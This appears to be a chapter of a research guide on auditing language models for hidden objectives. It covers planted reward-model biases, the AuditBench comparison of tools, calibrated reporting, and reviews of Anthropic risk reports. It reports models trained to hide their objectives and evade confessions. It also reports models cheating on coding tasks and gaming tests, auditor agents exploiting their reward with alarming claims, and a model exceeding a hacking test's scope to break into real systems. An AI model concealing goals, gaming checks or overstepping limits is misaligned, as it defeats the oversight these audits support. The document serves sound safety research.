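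Stopping without a finding requires a budget. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully declare an audit passed before its budget runs out, because an auditor who learns from each result might still find a problem later. For a behaviour that ordinary models never show, the budget follows from the earlier formula for rare behaviours: about 300 trials for a rate of 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives another formula for when ordinary models sometimes show the behaviour too:

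n = ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]

Here p_u is the rate of the behaviour in models with the problem, p_s is its rate in ordinary models, and τ is the likelihood ratio the auditor wants from n trials without the behaviour. If p_u is 1%, p_s is 0.5% and τ is 1/20, the auditor needs 595 trials, about twice as many as if ordinary models never showed the behaviour.

Even a large budget cannot make up for a poor search. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, auditors who already knew where a planted weakness was could find it with 15 to 25 observations, but those who followed simple fixed plans often passed systems that had one.

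### From odd behaviours to rival explanations

Auditors study behaviour first because this requires the least access and reveals oddities to explain in the later steps. They should try many kinds of task before following up any one oddity. For example, across 200 varied tasks, the model might add chocolate to soup, use needless decimals and remind people to vote, all much more often than the ordinary Haiku does.

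The auditor can use these findings for a second, more targeted search by describing the odd behaviours in plain text, without chat markers, and ending with "The root cause of these behaviors is that" for the model to complete. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, this elicited information about reward-model biases from the original chocolate model in 11.4% of samples, so 30 samples would have about a 97% chance of including some. Having the model write a user's turn did so in only 1.2% of samples. On the open replication, both methods worked before adversarial training but almost never afterwards, so an auditor should keep looking if they fail.

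The auditor should then write down several explanations before investigating any of them. Anthropic found that its investigator agent tended to fixate on early hypotheses, and people probably do this too. For example, the explanations for the chocolate model at this stage might be that it has unrelated habits, that it promotes certain products, or that it pursues high scores from some kind of grader. The reminders to vote count against the second explanation. Nothing so far distinguishes the first from the third, so the auditor has to look for evidence that would.

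### Data, features and probes

The auditor can use the model's odd behaviours to choose search terms for the training data. Searching for "chocolate" together with "decimal" should lead to the documents about the Oxford study, because few other texts would mention both as faults of AI models. The auditor should search the data from each training stage separately, since agents with access to all the data mostly looked in the wrong stage.

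The documents list 52 biases, many of which the auditor will not have tested. The auditor should set some of these aside for step 9 before testing the rest. The auditor can also search the later training examples for each bias. Five should be missing because the researchers held them out, which makes them especially useful as fresh cases.

The auditor examines the data before the features because documents are easier to read and check than lists of features. But an auditor who has read about reward models in the documents may then interpret unrelated features as being about them, so it would be better for someone who has not read the documents to do step 6.

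In their replication, Sheshadri and colleagues used an SAE that had not been trained on the documents. They examined the 20 features most active at the token that opens the assistant's turn. One was active where the model wrote needless decimals, recommended films or told users to vote, and also on the documents about the Oxford study. In the original Llama model, the feature responded mainly to technical text, including some about machine learning.

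A feature shared by such different behaviours is evidence that they have a common cause rather than being separate habits. But Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the answer when they found the feature, and they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team. The SAE in the 2026 audit of the Haiku version had no comparable feature. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA's output in that audit sometimes mentioned the Oxford study when the model was answering an ordinary request, such as one for an omelette recipe.

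The auditor can now use the list of biases to label data for a probe, separating answers in which the model followed a bias from answers in which it could have but didn't. The auditor might train the probe on 30 of the biases and test it on ten others, still leaving the reserved ones alone. An AUROC of, say, 0.85 on those ten would suggest that the biases have something in common inside the model, while 0.5 would fit better with separate habits. If the probe works, the auditor can run it on ordinary conversations to look for behaviours not on the list.

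If steps 5 and 6 produce no labels, the auditor can skip this step or use a general lie probe. A poor probe for the suspected objective would probably be worse than none, because it might appear to confirm the hypothesis its labels were based on.

### Interventions and fresh cases

Interventions come late because the auditor needs to know what to change. For the chocolate model, the natural candidate is the shared feature. For example, removing its direction might reduce the rate of biased answers from 60% to 20%, while equally large changes in random directions leave it above 55%. If the decimals and voting reminders disappeared along with the chocolate, that would be good evidence of a common cause. The auditor should return to step 4 if only the chocolate disappeared, and give more weight to the possibility that these behaviors are separate habits.

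The last step is to test predictions on fresh cases. Using cases that played no part in forming or adjusting the hypothesis guards against the auditor fitting an explanation to the results. But only cases that the model's training never covered can distinguish a shared objective from a set of trained habits.

The replication shows how much testing for held-out biases matters. Sheshadri and colleagues trained one version of the model on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, and another only to imitate the high-scoring ones. The first version also followed the held-out biases, but the second did not. An auditor who tested only trained biases might have reached the same conclusion about both models.

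For example, the auditor might predict that the model will follow each of the five held-out biases at least twice as often as the version trained only on the documents. The auditor records this prediction, writes 100 prompts for each bias, finalizes the judge's instructions and then runs the test once. If the prediction holds for only four of the five biases, the result mostly supports the explanation, and the auditor reports the failure too.

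The auditor needs strict rules to keep fresh cases fresh. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage by AI agents, divided its models into a development group and a held-out group, and recorded its plan before running any held-out model. If the researchers had to fix their testing software after running a held-out model, that model no longer counted as held out, and they had to start again with a new one. An auditor usually has only one suspect model, but can apply the same rule to prompts and behaviours. Each failed prediction then uses up cases, which limits how often the auditor can return to step 4.

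### Missing data or internal access

Without the training data, the auditor skips step 5 and relies more on features or on comparisons with an earlier version of the model. The NLA-equipped agents identified the chocolate model's root cause this way. The auditor also can't check which behaviours the training covered, so the fresh cases have to be ones that no training could have covered, such as an invented news article about a new preference of reward models.

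Without internal access, the auditor skips steps 6 and 7 and can intervene only by editing prompts or, if the company allows it, by fine-tuning the model. The auditor may still be able to prefill answers or have the model complete plain text, but most public interfaces offer only ordinary conversation. Auditors should ask specifically for prefilling and plain-text completion, since these forms of black-box access were more useful than activations in the largest tests of AuditBench.

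An auditor who has neither the data nor access to the model's internals is limited to steps 1 to 4, prompt edits and fresh cases. These may be enough to support a claim about a shared objective, but they are seldom enough to support a claim of concealment.

### Which tools helped in AuditBench

AuditBench (February 2026) compares tools rather than the order of steps, but its results are relevant to several of these steps. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in nearly every conversation, while others, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, appear only in a particular setting.

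The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on 3,000 conversations that showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They also trained each model to conceal its behaviour, using one of two methods. In the first, models imitated answers from which another model had removed any confession. The second, KTO, also trained them to avoid the original confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with two planting methods and two concealment methods gave 56 models.

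The investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could hold ordinary conversations with its target in all 13 tool configurations, and in 12 of them it had one other tool. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of target and tools.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
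|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain-text completion, with prompts written by a second model | 58.0% |
| User turns written by the target, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second model to write 20 or 100 different prompts at a time. The same methods were no better than ordinary conversation when the agent had to write each prompt itself. These results support starting an audit with a broad, automated search.

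How much the white-box tools helped depended on the target model. On models that had learned their behaviours from documents and learned to conceal them by imitation, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviours from conversations and were trained with KTO. The average success rate on these was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

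Plain-text completion also did much better on the models trained on documents, probably because it resembles their training text. The chocolate model first learned about its biases from documents too, so methods that succeed on it may do worse on an objective that arose from rewarded conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which kind of training best represents future models, and recommend testing tools on several kinds.

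An auditor could easily have mistaken one fault in the models for the hidden behaviour. The researchers scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviour they had not planted, and found that some models continued past the end of their answer and wrote the user's reply. Of the 2,240 transcripts with this fault, all but five came from KTO models. A bug had caused it by putting users' turns among the answers to imitate in about 11% of the training pairs. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. In the worst model, the rate of the fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

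### Why good evidence did not help the agents

Some of the tools produced useful evidence but did not help the agent win, partly because the agent hardly used them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text completion without a second model, the agent never tried the tool. When it could prefill answers, it often chose openings that the target would probably have written anyway. An auditor could prevent this by planning a minimum number of trials for each tool.

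Other tools distracted the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as without them. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that had nothing to do with the planted behaviours. Petri's transcripts helped it find a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them, but it found a concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Honesty steering caused a similar problem, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have. The agent had only 25,000 tokens, so following a false lead left fewer for the rest of the audit. It might help to keep a log with a budget for each lead, or to run the same tool on the original model before following anything up.

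The agent also failed to form the right hypothesis from good evidence. One model wrote code that passed the expected tests without solving the problem. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked whether the model was gaming the tests. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent called it sycophancy. Writing down rival explanations, each with a prediction, would at least have given the agent a reason to test whether the enthusiasm depended on the user's opinions or on the length of the conversation.

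White-box evidence helped when the agent used it to decide what to ask the target. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. Among versions that had learned this behaviour from documents and learned to conceal it by imitation, the agent identified it in one of 16 runs with conversation alone and eight of 16 with the SAE, whose features pointed to AI governance. It succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and 15 with prefilling that used a second model's prompts. Prefilling doesn't require access to the model's internals, so an auditor without that access could have done just as well in this case.

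These failures may be less common with stronger agents, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the second model's help may matter less as agents improve.

### Agents as auditors

In 2025, Anthropic built three agents that suit different parts of an audit. One holds hundreds of conversations in parallel to look for any concerning behaviour, as in step 3. It found seven of ten planted behaviours but produced many suspicious transcripts for a person to review. Another, the investigator, follows up hypotheses. It succeeded on the chocolate model mainly because it could use interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data.

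The remaining agent builds a test for a behaviour that a researcher describes, which would be useful in step 9. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. Anthropic developed and tested the investigator on the same game, so it may do worse on a new model despite the company's precautions.

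Training can improve such agents, but the choice of reward matters. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, October 2026) describes training Claude Haiku 4.5 to audit models with hidden behaviours written in their system prompts. Rosu and Wang first tried two simple rewards. One was Petri's score for how concerning the target's behaviour was, with ordinary production models as targets. The other was a yes-or-no reward on targets with planted behaviours. With both, the auditor learned to exploit the reward, much as the chocolate model did, by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established.

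Having a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario was more reliable, but this alone did not keep false alarms low. The researchers also had to include targets with nothing planted, which half of the training used in the best configuration.

After this training, the small Haiku model scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. Its score for avoiding false alarms was 99.6. Its realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, about the same as Opus's 13.1, but both scores are low, which suggests that targets could still often recognise the audits as artificial. The training also carried over to the AuditBench models, whose behaviours are in their weights instead of their prompts.

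Rosu and Wang grouped 81,000 transcripts by the strategy the auditor used. The auditors trained on simple rewards had become manipulative or pressed their targets for confessions. The best auditor ran controlled experiments, varying the scenario and wording to see how the target's responses changed. This supports the emphasis on comparisons and rival explanations in the order above, but only indirectly, because the judge may have preferred investigations that looked systematic.

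Before relying on an investigator agent, an auditor should run it on several models with nothing planted and count how often it reports a hidden objective. AuditBench does not include such models.

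## Reporting a calibrated conclusion

Developers and others use an audit's conclusion to make decisions, such as whether to release a model. They need to know how confident the auditor is and how often the auditor's confidence has been justified.

### Scoring an auditor's probabilities

When a calibrated auditor gives each of many models an 80% chance of having a hidden objective, about 80% of those models have one. Auditors can check their calibration by practising on a set of models, some of which have planted objectives.

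Calibration is not enough by itself. If 60% of the models have an objective, an auditor who says 60% every time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the models apart. Two common scoring rules reward both qualities. The Brier score is the average squared error:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the model has a hidden objective and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the auditor gave to the correct answer:

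log score = average of −ln(probability given to the correct answer)

Lower scores are better. In this invented example, two auditors examine the same five models.

| Model | Hidden objective? | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | Yes | 80% | 99% |
| 3 | Yes | 40% | 1% |
| 4 | No | 30% | 1% |
| 5 | No | 10% | 1% |
| Brier score | | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Log score | | 0.34 | 0.93 |

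Both auditors are on the right side of 50% for four of the five models, but B is almost certain about the one that both get wrong. Always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69. B has a better Brier score than that but a worse log score, because confident mistakes raise the log score much more. A single 0% for something true makes the log score infinite. The log score may therefore suit audits better when a confident all-clear could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

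With either rule, auditors can expect the best score by stating what they believe. For example, an auditor who is 70% sure that a model has an objective can expect a Brier score of 0.21 by saying 70%, but 0.30 by rounding up to 100%.

Checking calibration takes many predictions. If a perfectly calibrated auditor reports 80% confidence in their conclusion about each of 20 models, they will be correct on 16 of them on average, but any number from 13 to 19 would be unsurprising.

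### What five correct answers prove

When Treutlein and colleagues tested Anthropic's audit, Bowman classified all five models correctly. There are ten ways to choose three saboteurs from five models, so someone who knew there were three would have a 1 in 10 chance of guessing all five correctly. Someone who didn't know how many there were would have a 1 in 32 chance. If Bowman knew the number, even a perfect method would make this result only ten times as probable as guessing would. With ten models, five of them saboteurs, the 1 in 10 chance would fall to 1 in 252.

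The game provides even less evidence about calibration. Bowman put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model, so the Brier score is at worst about 0.10. But an auditor whose 97% predictions came true only 90% of the time would still get all three saboteurs right 73% of the time.

### Reporting a clean result

Suppose that an audit produces 2,100 transcripts of one model and finds no sabotage. If the transcripts are independent trials, the highest rate of sabotage that fits this result with 95% confidence is

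1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With n = 2,100, this limit is about 0.14%. A report should give the limit instead of saying that the model does not commit sabotage, because a rate of 0.14% would mean 1,400 cases in a million similar sessions.

Transcripts from an automated audit are rarely independent, however. The 2,100 or so in the saboteur test came from only about 700 seeds, and a model that behaves well in one scenario will probably behave well in a close variation of it. A rough correction from survey statistics is

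effective number of trials = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of transcripts per seed, and ρ is the correlation between transcripts from the same seed. With three transcripts per seed and a correlation of 0.5, 2,100 transcripts are equivalent to about 1,050 independent ones, and the limit rises to 0.28%. If transcripts from the same seed always have the same outcome, it rises to 0.43%. If the judge model also misses a fifth of the sabotage, the limit rises to about 0.53%.

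An audit can't set such a limit for situations it didn't cover. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's Mythos 5 model went beyond the scope of a hacking test in nine of 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organisations. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Thousands of clean transcripts from ordinary office work would have been a poor basis for predicting that rate.

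An auditor can also be wrong about what a search covered. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which its models might have reached the internet by mistake, and found three break-ins to real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a fourth break-in, in a set of transcripts with internet access that the scan had missed.

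The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding all four again is some evidence that the search works, though a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16.

A more direct way to measure an audit's power is to run the same procedure on test models with planted objectives and count how many it finds. Suppose it finds 12 of 20 and raises no false alarms. The estimated power is 60%, but the true figure could easily be between 36% and 81%. If a model had a 10% chance of having a hidden objective before the audit, a clean result would lower this to 4%, or to between 2% and 7% given the uncertainty about power. The auditor should also report how the test models learned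 their objectives, because the agents in AuditBench did much worse with some training methods than with others.

### What a report should contain

The table lists the main contents of a report, with invented entries for an audit of the chocolate model.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | 99% that the odd behaviours are more common than in the ordinary Haiku 3.5 |
| Objective | 75% that a shared objective explains them, if they are real |
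| Concealment | 90% that the model conceals this objective, if it has one |
| Rival explanations | Separate habits, 20%; something not yet considered, 5% |
| Access | Weights and fine-tuning examples, but no records from reinforcement learning; 80 hours |
| Tests | 14 run, of which five found nothing and two failed for technical reasons |
| Power | The same procedure found 12 of 20 planted objectives, with no false alarms on 20 ordinary models |
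| Dependence | The documents suggested which features to look for, so the two findings overlap |
| What would change the conclusion | If a repeat test finds fewer than two of the five held-out biases, the 75% falls below 40% |

The first three probabilities need to be reported with their conditions. A reader who saw only the 90% might think the model almost certainly has a concealed objective, but the probability that all three claims are true is 0.99 × 0.75 × 0.90, or about 67%.

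A list of every test lets readers judge whether the auditor has reported only the best results. The list should also include answers that changed during the audit. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, gives an example in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Three first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so. METR suspects that the follow-up may have put pressure on the five, but is very unsure how much this mattered. A report that gave both figures, five of 16 and then none, would let readers judge for themselves how much weight to give the change.

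The last item in the table commits the auditor to a prediction that someone else can check.

### Words, numbers and likelihood ratios

Many reports describe the likelihood of their conclusions in words, which readers may interpret very differently. Even official definitions differ, with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change using "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10% and US intelligence agencies using it for 5% to 20%. Auditors can use words as well as numbers, but only the numbers can be scored for accuracy.

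A single number can look more precise than the evidence justifies, so an auditor may prefer to report a range. The report should still include the auditor's best estimate, because a reader who has to make a decision will need one.

Another approach is to report only the strength of the evidence, as many forensic laboratories do. An expert who compares a suspect's DNA or glass fragments with a trace from a crime scene reports a likelihood ratio and leaves the probability of guilt to the court. On a widely used European scale, a ratio between 10 and 100 counts as moderate support, and one between 1,000 and 10,000 as strong support. On that scale, the better lie probes, with ratios of around 20, provide only moderate support.

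Reporting a likelihood ratio suits audits because people disagree widely about how common hidden objectives are. A ratio of 20 raises the probability of a hidden objective to about 17% for a reader who starts at 1%, and to about 83% for one who starts at 20%. If the auditor reports only a final probability, neither reader can tell how much of it came from the evidence and how much from the auditor's starting assumption.

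The usual mistake in reading a likelihood ratio is to treat it as the odds that the hypothesis is true. A finding that is 20 times more probable if the model has a hidden objective than if it doesn't does not make the objective 20 times more probable than not. Auditors may also have only a few dozen test models on which to base the ratio, whereas forensic laboratories can often use large databases. A sensible audit report would therefore give the likelihood ratio with its uncertainty, a starting probability with reasons, and the resulting final probability.

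### How Anthropic's reports reach a risk level

In 2026, Anthropic published several reports that use audits as part of an argument about catastrophic risk. They are some of the most detailed public examples, but they give their conclusions in words rather than numbers.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 considers whether the model has "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning goals that it pursues across many situations and that could lead to catastrophic sabotage. A model with such goals would also try to prevent their discovery, so they are close to what an audit for hidden objectives looks for. The company makes three claims:

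1. Its current training is relatively unlikely to produce such goals.
2. Its alignment assessment, which included simulated scenarios, interpretability and monitoring of real use, found no evidence of them.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide them from such an assessment.

Anthropic considers none of these three sufficient alone, but concludes from them together that the chance of such goals is very low. Its fourth claim is that the model's limited ability to reason secretly and carry out long plans would make serious harm very difficult under the company's safeguards. The overall risk of catastrophic sabotage is "very low but not negligible".

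The first claim is a starting probability, the second is a clean result, and the third is about the power of the assessment. Suppose that training has a 5% chance of producing such goals. If the assessment would catch 90% of them, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If it would catch only half, the chance is still about 2.6%, so the argument depends heavily on the third claim.

The chocolate model provides some of the support for the first claim. Anthropic points out that its researchers needed a lot of deliberate training to give that model a coherent objective and keep it from confessing. This is some evidence that a small mistake in ordinary training would not have the same result, but it is weaker for newer models, which are more capable and go through far more reinforcement learning.

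Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) on Claude Mythos Preview divides the risk into the chance that the model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds despite monitoring and security. The company describes its sources of evidence as often independent, but tests of the model's ability to act covertly contribute to both estimates. If those tests underestimate the model, it may be better than expected at hiding its goals during the audit and at evading the monitors afterwards, so both estimates would be too low.

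Anthropic also discloses errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. For example, its check for faulty training tasks missed some of them, and the company had not measured how well the check worked. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models". The comparison is informative, but readers can't tell from it whether the risk doubled or rose tenfold.

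The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a more formal structure, with eight main claims. According to the report, the models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and "very unlikely" to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about, and it is "somewhat likely" that the company could prevent a catastrophe if they did. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the overall rating for this kind of risk rose from "very low" in February to "low".

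*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, explains that each part of the risk is the probability of the misalignment, multiplied by the expected harm if it exists and by the fraction of that harm the company fails to prevent. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported rating the risk "very low", but chose "low" because recent security incidents had made it less certain. thezvi objects that neither term is strictly defined, and would lean towards "medium".

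Raising the rating because of uncertainty is reasonable. For example, an auditor might be 90% sure that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, but think there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the true figure is 5%. The overall probability is then about 0.6%, most of which comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If Anthropic had given numbers, it could have shown how much of the increase came from this kind of doubt and how much from new evidence about the models.

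In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". thezvi reports that the company later changed a February rating to "low", probably after discovering that the filters The Next Web describes had been off for some of its traffic. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction. Nobody can give these ratings a Brier score, and a catastrophe is so unlikely under either that years without one would not show which was right.

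A developer could instead publish predictions about smaller events and score them. For example, it could estimate the probability that outside testers will find a model deliberately evading a monitor within three months of its release.

### What reviewers accepted and disputed

METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report separates whether it agrees with each claim from whether Anthropic's reasoning supports it.

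| Claim about Opus 4.6 | Does METR agree? | Quality of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Yes | Sufficient |
| The assessment found no evidence of them | Yes | Sufficient |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide them | Uncertain | Significant issues |
| Limited abilities and safeguards make serious harm very difficult | Yes | Significant issues |
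| The overall risk is very low but not negligible | Yes | Significant issues |

METR accepted the conclusion but not the main argument for trusting the clean assessment. Anthropic had argued that generating new scenarios for each run reduced evaluation awareness. METR expected the model to recognise these scenarios as artificial anyway, and thought the results were not very informative without a study of how often this happened and how it affected behaviour.

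METR had also seen misbehaviour that the assessment missed. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, though it had not used identical methods for the two. On another set of long coding tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. Although none of this amounts to a hidden objective, an assessment that missed these problems might have missed others. METR only mostly agreed about three of the eight routes to catastrophe because the argument for each relied on the assessment.

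METR also writes that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is useful evidence, but Anthropic did not have it when it released the model, and a model waiting for a better opportunity would also have caused no major incident.

Several of METR's other criticisms are about calibration. Anthropic never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its conclusion. METR also wanted more predictions that could turn out false, especially about which long tasks the model could complete. It recommended keeping some assessment techniques away from the people who train the models, so that it would be harder to get good results on them through targeted fixes.

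The same problem came up in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the danger of AI speeding up technical research. METR cites its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from surveys like Anthropic's. It adds that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it can automate all of it.

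In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But the review found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which thezvi describes as AI automation doubling the pace of AI progress. Agreement on a broad word like "low" can therefore hide a more specific disagreement.

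A review's limits also affect how much weight to give the reviewer's agreement. For the Opus 4.6 review, METR saw the unredacted report and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. Anthropic revised the report in response, and METR then dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones. Anthropic could veto publication, but the only redaction changed the wording of a minor point. METR disclosed all of this and published both versions of its review.

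By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and the company again had a veto. For METR's November review, Anthropic also shared extensive private data. A reviewer who sees only a developer's written argument can find gaps in the reasoning but can't check whether the developer left out a failed test.

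## Independent replication of an audit

Someone has to repeat all or part of an audit to learn whether another auditor would reach the same conclusion about the model. A reviewer can't tell this just by reading the report.

### Four kinds of replication

| What the replicators do | Errors they can expose | Errors they leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the analysis on the same records | Mistakes in code or arithmetic, and choices missing from the report | Poor scenarios, and leads that nobody followed |
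| Have a second team audit the same model without knowing the first team's findings | Lucky guesses, and conclusions that depend on one team's favourite hypothesis | Faults in tools that both teams use |
| Use different methods on the same model | Faults in a single tool | Causes that affect all the methods, such as evaluation awareness |
| Use the same methods on a retrained or different model | Results that depend on one model or one training run | Biases in the methods, and mistakes about the original model |

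Rerunning an audit's analysis takes less work than other kinds of replication. Cooney and colleagues found a faulty threshold in Apollo's deception probe by checking the released code. But anyone who reanalyses the saved transcripts of a Petri audit is limited to the scenarios the first auditor chose.

A second team protects against the first team's misjudgements. Suppose a faulty tool misleads a team on 2% of models without hidden objectives, and the team misreads sound evidence on 8% of the rest. The team then wrongly reports a hidden objective in about 10% of these models. If a second team uses the same tool but its misjudgements are independent, both teams will be wrong on about 2.6% of the models. If the second team uses a different tool that also fails independently, this falls to about 1%.

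The second team must not already know the model's hidden objective, which rules out people and investigator agents that have read about the chocolate model. Publishing a test model and its hidden objective therefore ruins this kind of replication, though it makes the other kinds easier.

Different organisations tend to use different methods. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Anthropic told VentureBeat that designing test scenarios involves too many choices for one team to explore alone. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) applied the UK AI Security Institute's methods to four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. If an outside test like this agrees with a developer's test, the result is less likely to come from a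 quirk of the developer's scenarios, although a model that recognises one simulation may also recognise the other.

A different model can show how widely a method works, but a failure there does not show that the first audit was wrong.

### The open replication of the chocolate model

In December 2025, Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the chocolate model on Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, to teach the rebuilt model to act on the biases. This avoided the complex software that reinforcement learning requires.

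To make the pairs, the researchers sampled six answers to each prompt, four of them with instructions to exploit the biases. A language model counted how many biases each answer followed, and the researchers paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest.

The table compares the two models after all their training.

| Result | Original (Claude Haiku 3.5) | Replication (Llama 3.3 70B) |
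|---|---|---|
| Follows biases held out of training | Yes | Yes |
| Favours new preferences more when they belong to reward models | Gap grew by 11 percentage points in training | Small increase, within the uncertainty |
| Reveals the biases when writing a user's turn | 1.2% of samples | Near zero |
| Reveals the biases when completing plain text | 11.4% of samples | Near zero |
| Auditing game | Four human teams, three of which succeeded | None |

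The replication supports the claim that this kind of training can produce a shared objective, because the new model also followed biases it had not been trained to exhibit. The evidence from new preferences in news articles is much weaker for the new model than for the original.

The test of held-out biases is also sensitive to errors in the training data. When the researchers trained a version only to imitate high-scoring answers, it followed the held-out biases less than it had before that training. They suspect their filter missed some examples in which a held-out bias could have applied but didn't. A model that imitates those examples learns to leave the bias out. DPO may avoid this because the low-scoring answer in each pair usually leaves the bias out too.

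Concealment carried over strongly. After adversarial training, Claude obtained almost no confessions in 100 separate conversations, even when it knew the biases in advance.

The two sampling techniques in the table also failed, but the evidence is much stronger for one failure than for the other. The researchers tried each technique 100 times. A technique that works 1.2% of the time has about a two-in-three chance of producing at most one revealing sample in 100 tries, so the result for user turns is compatible with no change. For a technique that works 11.4% of the time, that chance is less than one in 10,000, so plain-text completion did become less effective.

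Both techniques had worked on the replication before its adversarial training, so neither Llama nor DPO alone can explain the failure. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that their adversarial training also protected against prompting methods it had not covered. The replication also left out the marker that Marks and colleagues had put before each invented document to keep the model from revealing its goal when given an empty prompt. This omission should, if anything, have made the replication easier to audit.

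An auditor who tried plain-text completion only on the original model would probably have recommended it, while one who tried it only on the replication would have called it useless. The method's hit rate on either model alone is therefore a poor guide to how well it works.

The replication's most promising lead was the feature shared by several biases, found using a public sparse autoencoder (SAE). The original audit used an SAE trained on the invented documents, so getting a lead from a general one is encouraging.

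But without an auditing game, nobody knows whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know the answer. Such a team might have taken it for a feature about chemistry and moved on.

### A later analysis of the same model

Because the model and its data were public, an independent researcher could look for features that distinguish answers hiding the objective from answers confessing it. The researcher ran 3,573 pairs of such answers through the model, with both answers in each pair replying to the same conversation. For each answer, the researcher averaged the activations at layer 50 over all tokens and used the SAE to convert the average into feature strengths.

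The SAE has 65,536 features. Testing them all at the usual 5% threshold could produce about 3,300 false positives by chance. The researcher therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 / 65,536 ≈ 7.6 × 10⁻⁷

This limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. According to the analysis, 43 features passed. One was often active when an answer began by praising the question, and another when the model described itself in stock phrases such as "As an AI language model".

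The main difficulty is that the concealing and confessing answers use different words, so a feature that distinguishes them might respond to polite evasion and have nothing to do with a hidden objective. To check this, the researcher ran the same texts through the original Llama. For the praise feature, the average difference between the two sets of answers was 0.0398 in the test model and 0.0200 in Llama, so about half of it was there before the training. For another feature, the difference was 0.0168 in the test model and about zero in Llama, which makes it a better candidate for something the training created.

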